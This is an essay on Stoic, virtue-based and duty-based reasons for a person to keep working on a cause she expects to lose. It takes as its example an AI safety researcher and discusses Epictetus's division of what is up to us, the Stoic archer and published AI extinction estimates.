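# Stoic, virtue-based and duty-based reasons for working on a cause that will probably fail

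## Working on a cause one expects to lose

People often keep working for an aim that they think will probably fail. Doctors try experimental treatments on patients they expect to die, and lawyers file appeals they expect the court to reject. Such an aim is a likely-lost cause, meaning that the person pursuing it thinks success is improbable but not impossible. The Stoics, a school that began in Athens around 300 BC, taught that a person can live well whatever comes of her efforts, and later writers on virtue and duty gave reasons for acting that do not depend on good odds. In the 2020s some people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm, took up these ideas because they had come to expect their own work to fail.

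A researcher who puts humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI at 1% has to decide whether to keep working, what to work on if she does, and how to judge herself as she works, given that she will most likely have nothing to show for it. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. She could have an excellent reason to continue and still think of herself as a failure, or she could be at peace with herself while working on the wrong thing.

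### Who expects catastrophe

Her estimate is extreme, but some real people give similar ones. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, which leaves a chance of avoiding it that is a hundredth of hers. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Ruby guesses at a 3% or 5% chance that things go well. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares calls the death of everyone "the most likely outcome". Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building superhuman AI with present methods. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky shares his view but declines to put a percentage on it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence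 Could Kill Humans* (2026).

Most researchers give much lower numbers. The AI Impacts project asked people who publish at leading AI venues to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About a quarter of respondents said 25% or more. AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. Only about one in ten of those invited replied.

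In a newer survey from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if it progresses rapidly up to 2030. If it progresses slowly, the median was 2%. These experts would presumably give a lower chance of extinction.

Some people inside the AI companies are at least as worried as the median researcher. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human values) at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Even unusually pessimistic groups mostly give estimates well below 99%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the median answer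 among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject was between 40% and 60% beforehand. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, and the most pessimistic, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg, said 60% to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

Others reject this kind of forecast. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one, and in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) he names centralized control of AI as the biggest danger. The mathematician Klainerman, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), calls predictions of imminent extinction irresponsible because they rely on AI improving itself without human help, whereas present systems get better at objectives that people supply. He compares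 the problem to making life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, biologists can produce many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, complains in Scripps News that nobody can prove or disprove the extinction claim. *You will be OK*, an essay by an alignment researcher at an AI company, with an addendum from January 2026, describes a vast improvement in most people's lives as the most likely outcome.

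None of these numbers is a measured frequency. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, gives 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. So the researcher may well be wrong about her 1%, and if she has good evidence against it, she should revise it before she looks for ways to live with it. But anyone who believes the odds are this bad, for this cause or another, has to answer the same three questions, whether or not they are right about the odds.

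### Outcomes, character and duty

The most obvious question for her is what her work will achieve. For consequentialists, who judge acts right or wrong by the value of their outcomes, this is ultimately the only question. Since she can't know the outcome in advance, she has to use expected value, which she calculates by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives, the same as saving five people for certain.

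Virtue ethicists start from character. They ask what a courageous, honest and just person would do in the researcher's place, and they regard having these traits as part of living well, whatever else the traits bring about. Duty-based reasons for an act do not come from the value of its results. If the researcher has promised a colleague to finish a safety evaluation, for example, the promise gives her a reason to finish it even if she thinks that nobody will ever act on its findings.

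People who write about their own situation tend to mix these kinds of reasons. Ruby asks how a good person would live in such times, and answers that they would keep trying, because a miracle is still possible and the future could be astronomically good. This sounds like virtue ethics, but the essay also says that consequentialist calculations determine what is virtuous. On this account, virtue is a convenient way to store those calculations, because human brains handle it better than explicit principles about consequences. A virtue ethicist could accept nearly all of Ruby's practical advice and still think that this gets the explanation backwards.

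### What low odds do to expected value

The cause's 1% chance of success doesn't settle whether a consequentialist should work on something else, because that chance is different from how much her work would change it.

Suppose that her career would raise humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 1.01%. That is an increase of 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives that she saves is

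0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000.

This sum doesn't depend on the 1% she started from, since going from 60% to 60.01% would be worth the same 800,000 lives. By this reckoning, a job in which she would certainly save a thousand people would be the better choice only if her safety work would raise the chance of survival by less than one in eight million. The sum counts only people alive now, but Ruby also counts the possible future, which is so large that its expected value stays enormous even when the probability of getting there is a few percent. Some consequentialists think that a calculation like this gives her all the reason she needs.

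However, this calculation depends heavily on a number she made up. Nobody can observe a change of 0.01 percentage points in humanity's chance of survival. If her real contribution were one in a billion, the expected value would be eight lives, and plenty of ordinary jobs would do better. Her contribution could even be negative, for example if her research helped someone build a dangerous system sooner.

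The 1% may also matter indirectly, through what it suggests about how much her work adds. Suppose the chance of success rises with total effort along an S-shaped curve, which is flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. A cause with a 1% chance might be on the flat stretch at the bottom, where one more person's effort adds very little. Ruby concludes that people should work harder and play less when they are on the steep part, and should not sacrifice quite so much of the present when they are at the bottom. Nobody knows whether AI safety is on such a curve, or where. But the possibility means that she can't settle the question just by multiplying 8 billion by a small number of her choosing. She needs to explain how her particular project would help.

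### Why bad odds wear people down

Suppose that she has such an account, and that the figure of 800,000 is right. She may still find it very hard to get out of bed. An expected value is an average over many possible outcomes, but she will live through only one, and she thinks it will almost certainly be failure. Even if humanity does survive, her own numbers imply only about a one in a hundred chance that her work made the difference (0.01 out of 1.01), and she would have no way of finding out. So she gets almost none of the usual signs that an effort is worth making. Ruby suspects that depression often arises from this kind of stuckness, when someone stops believing that she is on track for an acceptable outcome and loses motivation. In ordinary life that may even be useful, since it keeps people from persisting with plans that won't work. But if the expected-value argument is correct, her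 work is worth doing even though it will probably fail, and a general tendency to lose heart at long odds will mislead her. Losing heart can also make the odds look worse, which discourages her further. In Ruby's experience, a depressed person's predictions all tilt toward the negative. If that is right, depression might be part of the reason she puts the odds as low as 1%.

### Three uses of a Stoic or virtue framing

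At about this point, somebody recommends Stoicism to her or tells her to focus on being the kind of person who does the right thing. This advice can mean at least three things, and the people who give it don't always say which they mean.

Stoicism may be a way for the researcher to stay steady. She reminds herself every morning that the fate of the world is not in her hands, because she then sleeps better and gets more done. She need not hold any view about what is good or how to judge a life, since the only test is whether the reminder helps. *You will be OK* similarly advises readers to focus on the possibilities other than the doom they can't control, and to live from day to day on the hypothesis that they will be fine. This is fairly easy for someone who, like its author, expects things to go well, but the researcher would be living by a hypothesis that she thinks is 99% likely to be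 false. Ruby rejects any comfort that comes from pretending to be in a different situation, because it spoils one's plans, and recommends making room for the unpleasant feelings instead. Both kinds of advice are meant to keep people functioning, but they differ on how much a person can avoid thinking about the likely outcome before her judgment suffers.

The same words may also offer a standard for judging oneself, by which she will have done well if she did her best with what she had, even if everyone dies. Duncan Sabien proposes almost exactly this in "A Way to Be Okay", one of the essays for people distressed about AI collected in Scammell and DivineMango's *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (2022). He suggests defining victory as having done the best one could throughout, so that even the end of the species, terrible as it would be, "can't quite cut at the core of you". The compilation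 also quotes Soares, who writes that "we will be measured only by what actually happens". He then drops the self-judgment that would probably make this standard crushing for someone at 1%. He sees no point in guilt and thinks people need only take whichever available action looks most likely to lead to a good future. He and Sabien hold opposite views on how to measure success but give nearly the same advice about what to do next. Yudkowsky's 2022 post "Death With Dignity" combines the two uses, advising readers not to stake their emotions on survival while proposing a way to score what they do.

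Finally, the advice may be a claim about value, namely that her honesty and courage are good in themselves, so something worthwhile will have existed even if her work changes nothing and nobody is left to remember it. The ancient Stoics went further and held that virtue is the only good. Whether either claim is true doesn't depend on whether it comforts anyone.

The difference matters in practice when she has to choose between projects. Suppose one is a tedious audit that would raise the chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points, and the other is a brave public protest that would raise it by 0.001. In expected lives, that is 800,000 against 80,000. If she uses Stoic ideas only to stay steady, they give her no reason to prefer the protest. Neither does a standard of having done her best, as long as "best" means best for humanity's survival as far as she could tell. But if she believes that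 courage is valuable enough in itself, the protest could come out ahead, even though it would save 720,000 fewer lives in expectation. A virtue ethicist could reply that letting that many people die for the sake of a braver-looking act would be vain rather than courageous, and that a truly virtuous person would choose the audit. In that case, believing that virtue is valuable in itself would not change her choice. Whether it would depends on what virtue consists in, and on how much of it is concern for the people the work is meant to save.

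## What is up to us and what is not

When the researcher reminds herself that the fate of the world is not in her hands, she is using advice that goes back to Epictetus, who spent his youth as a slave in the Roman Empire and later taught philosophy. His student Arrian recorded his teaching in the *Discourses* and the much shorter *Handbook*. Both begin by dividing things that are up to us from things that are not, a division modern writers call the dichotomy of control. Epictetus asked for much more than the common summary, "focus on what you can control", and someone who follows only that summary may not get the calm he promised.

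### Where Epictetus draws the line

At the start of the *Handbook* Epictetus names four things that are up to us: judgment, impulse, desire and aversion. He says the body, property, reputation and public office are not up to us, and in the *Discourses* he adds parents, brothers, children and country. He excludes even the body because he counts something as up to us only if nobody and nothing else can block it, and an illness can stop a person's body from doing what she decides.

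His four terms have technical meanings. According to Dickinson College Commentaries' *What Is and Is Not in Our Control*, desire aims at what a person thinks is good, aversion turns her away from what she thinks is bad, and impulse moves her toward what she thinks is appropriate to do. In an example from Living Stoicism's *Some things are what?* (2023), liking apples is a desire, and deciding to eat the one on the table is an impulse. Both rest on judgments about what is good and what to do.

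The Stoics thought that a person makes such a judgment before every deliberate action. Suppose the researcher's funder writes to say that it is ending her project. She receives what the Stoics call an impression, which may contain, besides the news, the thoughts that this is a disaster and that she should give up. She can accept or refuse each thought, and the Stoics call accepting it assent. If she assents to the first, she becomes distressed, and if she assents to the second, she gives up. Epictetus wants his students to practise stopping before they assent. They should tell every upsetting impression that it is only an impression, and then ask whether it concerns something that is up to them. If it doesn't, they should be ready to answer that it is nothing to them.

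In the first chapter of the *Discourses*, Epictetus explains why so much depends on this one ability. A person can learn from grammar how to write to a friend but not whether to write, and from music how to play the lyre but not when to play it. Only reason can examine both itself and the other abilities. Epictetus often calls this power *prohairesis*, roughly the capacity for choice, and he thinks that a person is this capacity, while her body is on loan. He imagines a man threatening to put him in irons, and answers that the man can chain his leg but not even Zeus can overpower his choice. Similarly, the researcher's employer can dismiss her and delete her audit, but it can't make her conclude that an unsafe system is safe.

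### Why calm should follow

Epictetus argues for calm in the second chapter of the *Handbook*. Someone who desires a thing, he says, expects to get it and is disappointed if she doesn't. Someone who is averse to a thing expects to escape it and thinks herself unfortunate if it reaches her. If she desires health or fame, other people and bad luck can disappoint her, but nobody else can prevent her from judging well. So if she desires only good judgment and is averse only to bad judgment, nobody else can disappoint her.

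Epictetus tells beginners to go further and suspend all desire for now. They should go about their ordinary business on impulse alone, holding their plans lightly, and be averse only to their own bad choices. A student of his would presumably tell the researcher to stop desiring humanity's survival as if her own good depended on it, but to keep working for it.

This argument needs a claim about value as well as one about control. Passengers on a falling plane know they can't steer it, and that doesn't usually calm them. If the researcher thinks the death of eight billion people would be terrible for her as well as for them, learning that she can't prevent it makes her situation worse. She becomes calm only if she also believes that nothing outside her own choice can be good or bad for her in the strict sense. The Stoics believed this, and they called everything except virtue and vice indifferent.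 Living Stoicism points out that they didn't mean unimportant, since they held that all our actions should serve the common good. In their view, she should try to save people, but her own good doesn't depend on succeeding.

Epictetus offers some evidence for the premise in the fifth chapter of the *Handbook*. He says that people are troubled by their judgments about things and not by the things themselves, and that death can't be frightening in itself, or Socrates would have found it so. Socrates stayed calm when he saw his death coming, which shows that people don't have to fear death, but not that he was right to be calm, since a man who had badly misjudged a real danger would be calm too. So even if the researcher finds that Epictetus's method works, she can't conclude from her peace of mind that he was right about what is good and bad.

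Merlin CCC's *What's Up to Us* (2023), a paper written for an evening's discussion, makes a related complaint about the opening chapter. Epictetus describes how free we would be if we accepted his picture of a human being, but he doesn't argue there that it is true. The paper looks for the missing argument in Simplicius, a Platonist who wrote a commentary on the *Handbook* in the sixth century. Simplicius considers someone who objects that tyrants and our own emotions often force us to do things. He answers that we still choose the act, because it seems better to us than what we were threatened with, and that other people refuse under the same threat.

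This is a good reply to the claim that threats bypass our choices altogether. It works less well for depression or exhaustion, which can change how things look to a person before she starts to weigh them. The researcher may be able to reject the thought that everything is lost, but if depression has made all her forecasts too pessimistic, she'll have trouble noticing that this thought needs rejecting.

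### Calm and hiding one's feelings

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus (55–135 C.E.)*, the happiness Epictetus taught people to seek included both freedom from passion and "good feelings". The Stoics wanted to be free of passions such as fear and anger, which they thought came from false judgments about what is good and bad. This is different from being stoic in the everyday sense of not showing what you feel. A person who keeps a straight face while believing that she has lost everything has hidden her distress, but she still holds the false judgment that caused it.

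The Stoics didn't expect anyone to stop reacting. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius tells of a Stoic philosopher who turned pale during a storm at sea. When a fellow passenger asked him about it afterwards, the philosopher took out a book of Epictetus, which explained that sudden danger will briefly shake even a wise person, before he has time to reason. Unlike other people, the wise person doesn't go on to agree that something terrible is happening. So if the researcher reads an alarming result and feels a jolt of fear, she hasn't yet failed by Stoic standards.

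A questionnaire about whether people keep their feelings to themselves therefore doesn't measure what Epictetus taught. His method could help those who learn it even if people who score high on the questionnaire have worse lives than others. To test the method, an experimenter would have to assign people at random to training in it or to a comparison group, and see whether the trained group became less distressed. Even if the training clearly succeeded, it could halve the researcher's worrying by making her care less about whether her audit is any good. For her purposes, a trial would also have to measure how well people worked afterwards.

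### "Up to us" or "under our control"

Some modern readers of Epictetus think that "dichotomy of control" comes from a mistranslation. The Greek is *eph' hēmin*, which is close to "upon us". Pendason (2024), in *What is Up to Us?*, blames William Abbott Oldfather, who translated it as "under our control" in 1928, where earlier translators had generally written "in our power" or similar. The eight English versions that Living Stoicism compares support this dating. Elizabeth Carter wrote "in our power" in 1758 and Rolleston wrote "depend upon ourselves" in 1881, while the two most recent translators, A. A. Long and Robin Waterfield, write "up to us".

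Living Stoicism argues that Epictetus is talking about ownership, about which things are ours and which are not. The context supports this fairly well. In the same chapter Epictetus keeps warning against treating what belongs to others as one's own, and elsewhere he uses "mine" and "yours" in place of the disputed phrase. The grammatical argument, that *hēmin* indicates possession, is weaker, because Greek normally uses that form by itself to say that something belongs to us, and here it follows a preposition. Dickinson College Commentaries give both "under our control" and "up to us" as translations of the whole phrase.

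Oldfather also wasn't the first to understand it in roughly this way. Simplicius explains that Epictetus means the things over which we have authority, and Simplicius's modern translators also use the word "control" in the passage that Merlin CCC quotes. Even people who prefer the newer translation often talk about control. The Montreal Review's *Some things are up to us and some are not*, for example, goes straight on to explain that we can control our internal states. So "control" isn't simply an error, but it can easily suggest a kind of control that the Stoics didn't have in mind.

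Susanne Bobzien, a historian of ancient philosophy, has done the most to explain why. When people today say that something is under their control, they usually mean that they could do it or not do it. The early Stoics couldn't have meant this, because they thought that prior causes determine every event, including every human choice. For them, what is up to us is what comes about through us. Chrysippus, the third head of the school, compared a person to a cylinder on a slope, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* recounts. Somebody has to push the cylinder, but it rolls because it is round. In the same way, an impression may prompt a person to act, but what she does depends on her character. If a thoroughly honest auditor can't bring herself to falsify a result, the Stoics would say that her honest report is still up to her, and that it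 would be absurd to withhold praise because she was incapable of lying.

The idea that something is up to a person only if she could have done otherwise came into the discussion later. Sellars, in *Stoics Against Stoics in Cudworth's A Treatise of Freewill*, shows how easily people read it back into Epictetus. The seventeenth-century philosopher Ralph Cudworth borrowed the phrase "up to us" from Epictetus to argue against Stoic determinism, but gave it a meaning that only Alexander of Aphrodisias, a later follower of Aristotle, had spelled out. Alexander turned the Stoics' cylinder analogy against them. He said that a round thing has to roll once somebody pushes it, and if people are like that, a bad person's character compels him to act badly. The Stoics can answer that we still have reason to correct him, and they did think of punishment as a way of improving people. But they have to accept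 that a person can be answerable for a judgment she couldn't have made differently at that moment.

Epictetus is also stricter than the early Stoics about what is up to us. Chrysippus counted some of our actions as up to us, if we are their cause. Epictetus points out that somebody can hold me down when I decide to go for a walk, so only my decision is safe from interference. Chrysippus could therefore say that completing the audit is up to the researcher, while Epictetus would say this only of her decision to do it and the judgments she makes along the way.

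If somebody lying awake in fear thinks that her mental states are under her control in the modern sense, she'll expect to be able to switch the fear off, and when she can't, she'll have one more failure to worry about. Epictetus thinks that the fear is hers because it comes from something she believes, and that she should instead find out what she believes and whether it is true. This can take years. His training programme for it began with desire and aversion, went on to impulse and appropriate action, and ended with assent, so that students would learn not to accept anything rashly.

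### If the outcome is already settled

The Stoics' belief in fate makes their advice look even less suitable for a likely-lost cause. If the future is already fixed, humanity will survive or it won't, and the researcher has no reason to work. Ancient philosophers knew this as the Lazy Argument. In the version Cicero reports, it has always been true either that you will recover from your illness or that you won't, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

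Chrysippus replied that fate doesn't settle outcomes separately from what leads to them. If you are fated to recover, that may well be because you will call a doctor, in which case the call is fated too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that seeking treatment isn't pointless, even for someone who thinks the result has been fixed from eternity. You can use this reply without accepting the Stoics' view of fate. The researcher's 1% is presumably an estimate of the chance of success if people like her keep working. If they all stopped because the number was so low, the estimate would no longer apply, and a new one would probably be lower.

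### Influence comes in degrees

A more practical objection is that people can influence most of the things they care about without fully controlling them. A student doesn't control her exam result, but she has a lot of influence over it. A voter has a tiny influence over an election, and nobody has any over yesterday's weather. Epictetus classes all of these as not up to us. If the researcher used his list to decide where to put her effort, she would have no more reason to attend to her own health or her colleagues' opinion of her audit than to the orbit of Jupiter, which she can't affect at all.

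The contemporary philosopher William Irvine divides things into those we control completely, those we don't control at all, and those we control partly. Winning a tennis match is in the third group. Irvine recommends that a player aim to play as well as she can rather than to win. She can then lose to a better opponent and still achieve her goal. She also doesn't give up much chance of winning, since playing her best is normally the way to win.

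A defender of Epictetus would reply that Irvine's middle group isn't needed, because anything in it can be divided into parts that are up to us and parts that aren't. In the match, the player's decisions are up to her, but her opponent, the wind and the state of her knees aren't. Irvine's proposed goal, playing as well as she normally can, has to be divided in the same way. She may get a cramp in the second set that prevents her from playing that well, so by Epictetus's standard only trying to play well is up to her.

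Separating things into parts this way answers the complaint that Epictetus's two groups leave something out. It also shows that he wasn't sorting projects into those that deserve effort and those that don't. He says so in the second book of the *Discourses*, where he compares life to a board game. The counters and dice are indifferent, and nobody can know how the dice will fall, but the player's job is to use the throw carefully and skilfully. He adds that someone planning a voyage can choose the pilot, the crew and the day. If a storm then sinks the ship, the traveller has done her part and can drown without complaining to the gods.

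Choosing a pilot well requires knowing which pilots are likely to reach port. Degrees of influence are likewise part of what a person has to get right when she judges what to do, rather than a third category alongside what is up to us and what isn't. Suppose she picks a brave protest over a tedious but far more useful audit because both outcomes are equally "not up to her". She has made a bad judgment, and Epictetus thought her judgment was the one thing she had to answer for. She can use the division to work out what she is answerable for, but not to decide how to spend her time.

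### What the researcher can settle

Writers have begun to apply this to AI. *On Singularity and the Stoics*, by the philosopher Bernardo Bolaños and the sociologist Jorge Luis Morton Gutierrez, recommends Stoicism as an approach to the risks of AI. Others give the example of a safety researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards and has to decide whether to object to publishing it. She doesn't have the final word on publication, but she can decide whether to speak up.

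The researcher with a 1% chance of success can decide whether to report a result that will embarrass her employer, how confident to sound about it, and whether to admit that a colleague's criticism was right. She can influence whether her team acts on the result, and may very slightly influence whether a company on another continent delays a dangerous system. Epictetus would tell her that only her decisions are her own, and that she should accept whatever else happens.

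She could easily use this as an excuse. Suppose she finds a serious flaw, describes it in the appendix of a sixty-page report, sends the report to a manager who is on leave, and hears nothing. She tells herself that she did her part and that other people's reactions aren't up to her. She is right about their reactions, but she chose to put the flaw in an appendix and not to telephone anyone, and she is now choosing not to write again. Epictetus's rule is to make the best of what is up to us and take everything else as it comes, and she hasn't done the first part. Before she decides that something is not up to her, she needs to check that there is nothing more she can usefully do about it.

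Epictetus addresses the worry of being no use to anyone in chapter 24 of the *Handbook*, where a student complains that he won't be able to do anything for his city. Epictetus asks whether the student wouldn't be helping the city by giving it another trustworthy and respectful citizen. In the commentary that Merlin CCC discusses, Simplicius goes further and claims that such a citizen is more useful to the city than a blacksmith, and more useful still if he teaches others to be like him.

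A consequentialist will object that a trustworthy researcher who never finishes an audit hasn't done much for the people whose lives depend on it. The comparison with the blacksmith also supports her less than it seems to, because Epictetus mentions craftsmen to make the point that each person should do his own job, and hers is to do audits. But consequentialists could accept one of the chapter's warnings too. Epictetus asks what use the student will be to the city if he throws away his honesty to benefit it. Someone who believes that the world is about to end will be tempted to exaggerate a finding so that people listen. If they catch her, they may not listen the next time, when she is right.

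Simplicius lived when mobs and officials persecuted philosophers, and the same paper suggests that he had in mind a passage of Plato's *Republic* about a philosopher in an unjust city who can't find any ally and would be killed before he did anyone any good. The philosopher keeps quiet and minds his own affairs, like a man sheltering behind a wall in a storm. Plato's advice might suit someone who has no way to help, but the researcher doesn't seem to be in that position. She has colleagues, and on her own figures she can still add 0.01 percentage points.

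Some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, recommend Epictetus to friends who despair over war or climate change. They add that someone who has thought carefully and sees no possibility of success should work on a cause where she can make progress. This fits Epictetus well, since her choice of cause is up to her. The advice doesn't apply to every cause that will probably fail, because a 1% chance of success is still a possibility.

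### Heroic responsibility

Yudkowsky has described what seems to be the opposite attitude. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his rewriting of the children's books, the hero explains to a friend what he calls heroic responsibility. If you report a problem to a teacher who does nothing, you can't say that you followed the rules and that the rest was the teacher's job. You are responsible for whatever happens, and you keep going until somebody has solved the problem.

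There is a good case for thinking this way, and the flaw in the appendix illustrates it. In a large organization, everyone can do their assigned part correctly and the flaw can still go unfixed. The auditor reported it, the manager forwarded it, and the engineer was waiting for instructions. It takes only one person who feels answerable for the result to telephone all three. Someone who reads Epictetus as permission to stop at her assigned part will not make those calls, and in AI safety the harm could be very great if nobody does.

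Some AI safety campaigners think it is a harmful delusion to suppose that one person must be able to fix the problem alone. They argue that averting a catastrophe will take small contributions from many people, some of whom may not make them, so everyone could die without any particular campaigner being at fault. In their experience, people who can't accept this try to keep the danger in mind at all times, as if refusing to live normally were a way of fighting it. These people also mistake urgency for seriousness. They would rather make a video that might change a million minds next week than spend years building a protest movement, because they can make the video by themselves. Some tell themselves that they only have to hold out for three years, after which they will either have won or be dead, and a few become so worn out that dying starts to look like a relief.

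If catastrophe might really come in three years, somebody ought to be working on what can help within three years, but that doesn't justify panic. Suppose the researcher can spend six years on a campaign that would raise the chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points if she finishes it, and do nothing if the catastrophe comes first. She thinks there is a 30% chance that she has six years, so the campaign's expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 percentage points. If a series of quick projects would reliably add 0.001, the campaign is still three times as good, even though she thinks she probably won't get to finish it. The quick projects become the better choice if her chance of having six years is below 10%. Short timelines can therefore be a good reason to work on short projects, but she has to do the calculation to find out, and someone who is panicking is likely to skip it. These numbers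 also leave out any good the campaign does along the way, which would make it better still.

Heroic responsibility combines two ideas that she could separate. The first is the rule that she shouldn't stop at her assigned part if she could do something else useful. Epictetus has no reason to object to this, since whether she goes on is up to her. The second is the verdict that if the effort fails, the failure is her fault. With a 1% chance of success, she can expect this verdict almost regardless of how well she works, so she can learn very little from it about what to do differently. Epictetus rejects the verdict. He tells distressed people to blame their own judgments rather than other people, but he adds that blaming oneself is what a beginner does, and that someone who has finished her education blames neither others nor herself.

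It may be hard for people to keep asking what else they could usefully do if they no longer blame themselves for failure. Some probably make the extra phone call only because they couldn't forgive themselves otherwise, and without that feeling they might stop calling. For them, some guilt may do more good than harm. But a person can ask the question without believing that eight billion deaths will be her fault, and she may well find it easier to answer when she isn't frightened of the answer.

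## Aiming at an outcome without needing to reach it

Suppose the researcher has stopped blaming herself for what isn't up to her. She still needs an aim for her work, and the obvious one is the survival of humanity, which she expects to fail to secure. The Stoics thought a person could work as hard as possible for a result while denying that she needed it, or even that it was good. Their critics found this absurd and were still arguing about it more than two hundred years later.

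### Worth choosing but not good

Cicero's *De Finibus* (1931 translation), a dialogue of 45 BC, contains some of the best surviving evidence for the Stoic view. The Roman statesman Cato, who speaks for the school, begins with infants, who seek what keeps them healthy before they have felt any pleasure or pain. He infers that it is natural for every creature to seek some things and avoid others. As people learn to reason, they come to value the order in their choices far more than the things they choose. Cato compares this to meeting someone through a friend and growing fonder of the new acquaintance than of the friend.

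The Stoics held that virtue is the only good. Health, wealth and freedom from pain are indifferent, but Cato says that they have a value of their own and that we have adequate grounds for preferring them to their opposites. Zeno, who founded the school, took his name for these preferred indifferents from the language of a royal court, where people spoke of promoting officials to the ranks just below the king but never of promoting the king himself. Health similarly ranks below virtue, and no amount of health adds up to virtue, because the two kinds of value aren't on the same scale.

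The Stoic Aristo, a pupil of Zeno's, rejected this and held that indifferent things don't differ in value at all. Cato replies that this would throw the whole of life into confusion, since wisdom would have no function. A wise doctor would have no more reason to prescribe a medicine than a poison. So a Stoic needs some indifferents to be worth choosing, and the Stoics called this kind of choice "selection". Humanity's survival would presumably be a preferred indifferent too, since life and health are, so the researcher would select it over extinction.

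### The archer

Cato denies that this leaves her with two ultimate aims, survival and virtue, though it seems to. He asks us to imagine a man trying to send a spear or an arrow straight at a target. The man has to do everything he can to aim straight, and doing so is his ultimate end. Hitting the target is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". *The Metaphor of the Stoic Archer, Explained* (Burton, 2022) quotes another translation, in which the hit is "to be selected but not sought". If a gust of wind carries the arrow away, the archer has still done what he set out to do.

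Sellars, in *Stoicism and the Art of Archery*, credits the comparison to Antipater, who led the school in the second century BC. The ancient anthologist Stobaeus preserved two of Antipater's definitions of the end, or ultimate goal, of life, though neither mentions an archer. One is to go on selecting what accords with nature and rejecting what is contrary to it. The other is to do everything in one's power, constantly and without deviating, to obtain the things that nature prefers. Both place the end in the person's own activity, but the second is more explicit about effort. A researcher who picks a useful audit over a useless one has selected well, but if she then carries it out carelessly, she hasn't done everything in her power.

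Greek philosophers used the word stochastic, from the verb for aiming, for skills such as medicine and navigation, in which good work can fail. Klein (2014) explains in *Of Archery and Virtue* that a patient may die despite the doctor's best efforts or recover despite her blunders. Aristotle therefore distinguished the end of medicine, which is health, from the doctor's job, which is to promote health as far as possible. He added that "even those whose recovery is impossible may be properly treated". The historian of philosophy Gisela Striker connects this with the old joke that the operation was successful but the patient died.

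Aristotle's distinction is enough to show that the researcher can do her job well even if her cause fails. But he also thought that the job exists for the sake of its end, so if health were worth nothing, nobody would have a reason to practise medicine. The Stoics couldn't say the same about virtue, because they held that its value doesn't depend on any result.

### Why aim there and not elsewhere?

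Carneades, a skeptic who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC and could argue either side of a question, challenged the Stoics on this point. He argued that no skill is concerned only with itself. Medicine is concerned with health, and navigation with steering a ship. If wisdom is the skill of living, as the Stoics said, it must also aim at something outside itself, and people must practise it for the sake of that thing.

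Klein reconstructs the dilemma that follows. The Stoics could say that happiness includes virtue and the things virtue aims at, but then virtue is no longer enough for happiness. Or they could say that people have two ultimate ends, their happiness and these further results, but then they would have to give up the principle, which they shared with most Greek philosophers, that a rational person does everything for the sake of a single end, her own happiness. Carneades accused them of taking the second option without admitting it.

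Plutarch took up the attack around AD 100. In his dialogue *On Common Conceptions* (*De communibus notitiis adversus Stoicos*), a speaker asks who does more than the Stoics to pervert the ideas that everybody shares. One of Plutarch's examples is an archer who does everything in his power in order to do everything in his power, rather than to hit the target. Plutarch says we would think anyone who described an archer this way was talking in riddles. He also reports a view that Antipater resorted to such formulas only because Carneades had cornered him.

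The researcher could ask the same question about her own work. If doing her best is a good and everyone's survival is not, why should she do her best at auditing AI systems rather than at juggling, which takes at least as much concentration to do well? A Stoic will say that survival, though indifferent, is preferred. But then survival must give her a reason to act, and Stoics hold that all her ultimate reasons come from happiness, to which survival contributes nothing. Rachel Barney's "A Puzzle in Stoic Ethics" (2003) discusses the closely related problem of how indifferent things can guide a wise person's deliberation.

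### Dancing and ball games

Klein thinks that the Stoics had a good answer, and that modern scholars have missed it because they adopted Carneades's picture of virtue as a stochastic skill. On his reading, Cato is pointing out how odd a Stoic archer would be, since ordinary archers want to hit their targets, rather than saying that virtue is like archery. This contradicts Sellars, who treats archery as the Stoics' own analogy. Two details in Cicero favour Klein. Cato introduces the archer to deny that the Stoics have two ultimate goods, which was Carneades's accusation. Soon afterwards he says that wisdom is like acting and dancing, in which the end is the performance itself, and unlike seamanship or medicine.

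Dancing shows that an activity can be worthwhile without producing anything, but games better explain why anyone should aim at a target. Klein borrows an example from the contemporary philosopher Thomas Hurka, who points out that a small ball lying in a hole has no value, though getting it there from 220 yards in a single stroke may be a fine achievement. The value is in how the golfer plays, but she has to aim at the hole to play well, however beautiful her stroke.

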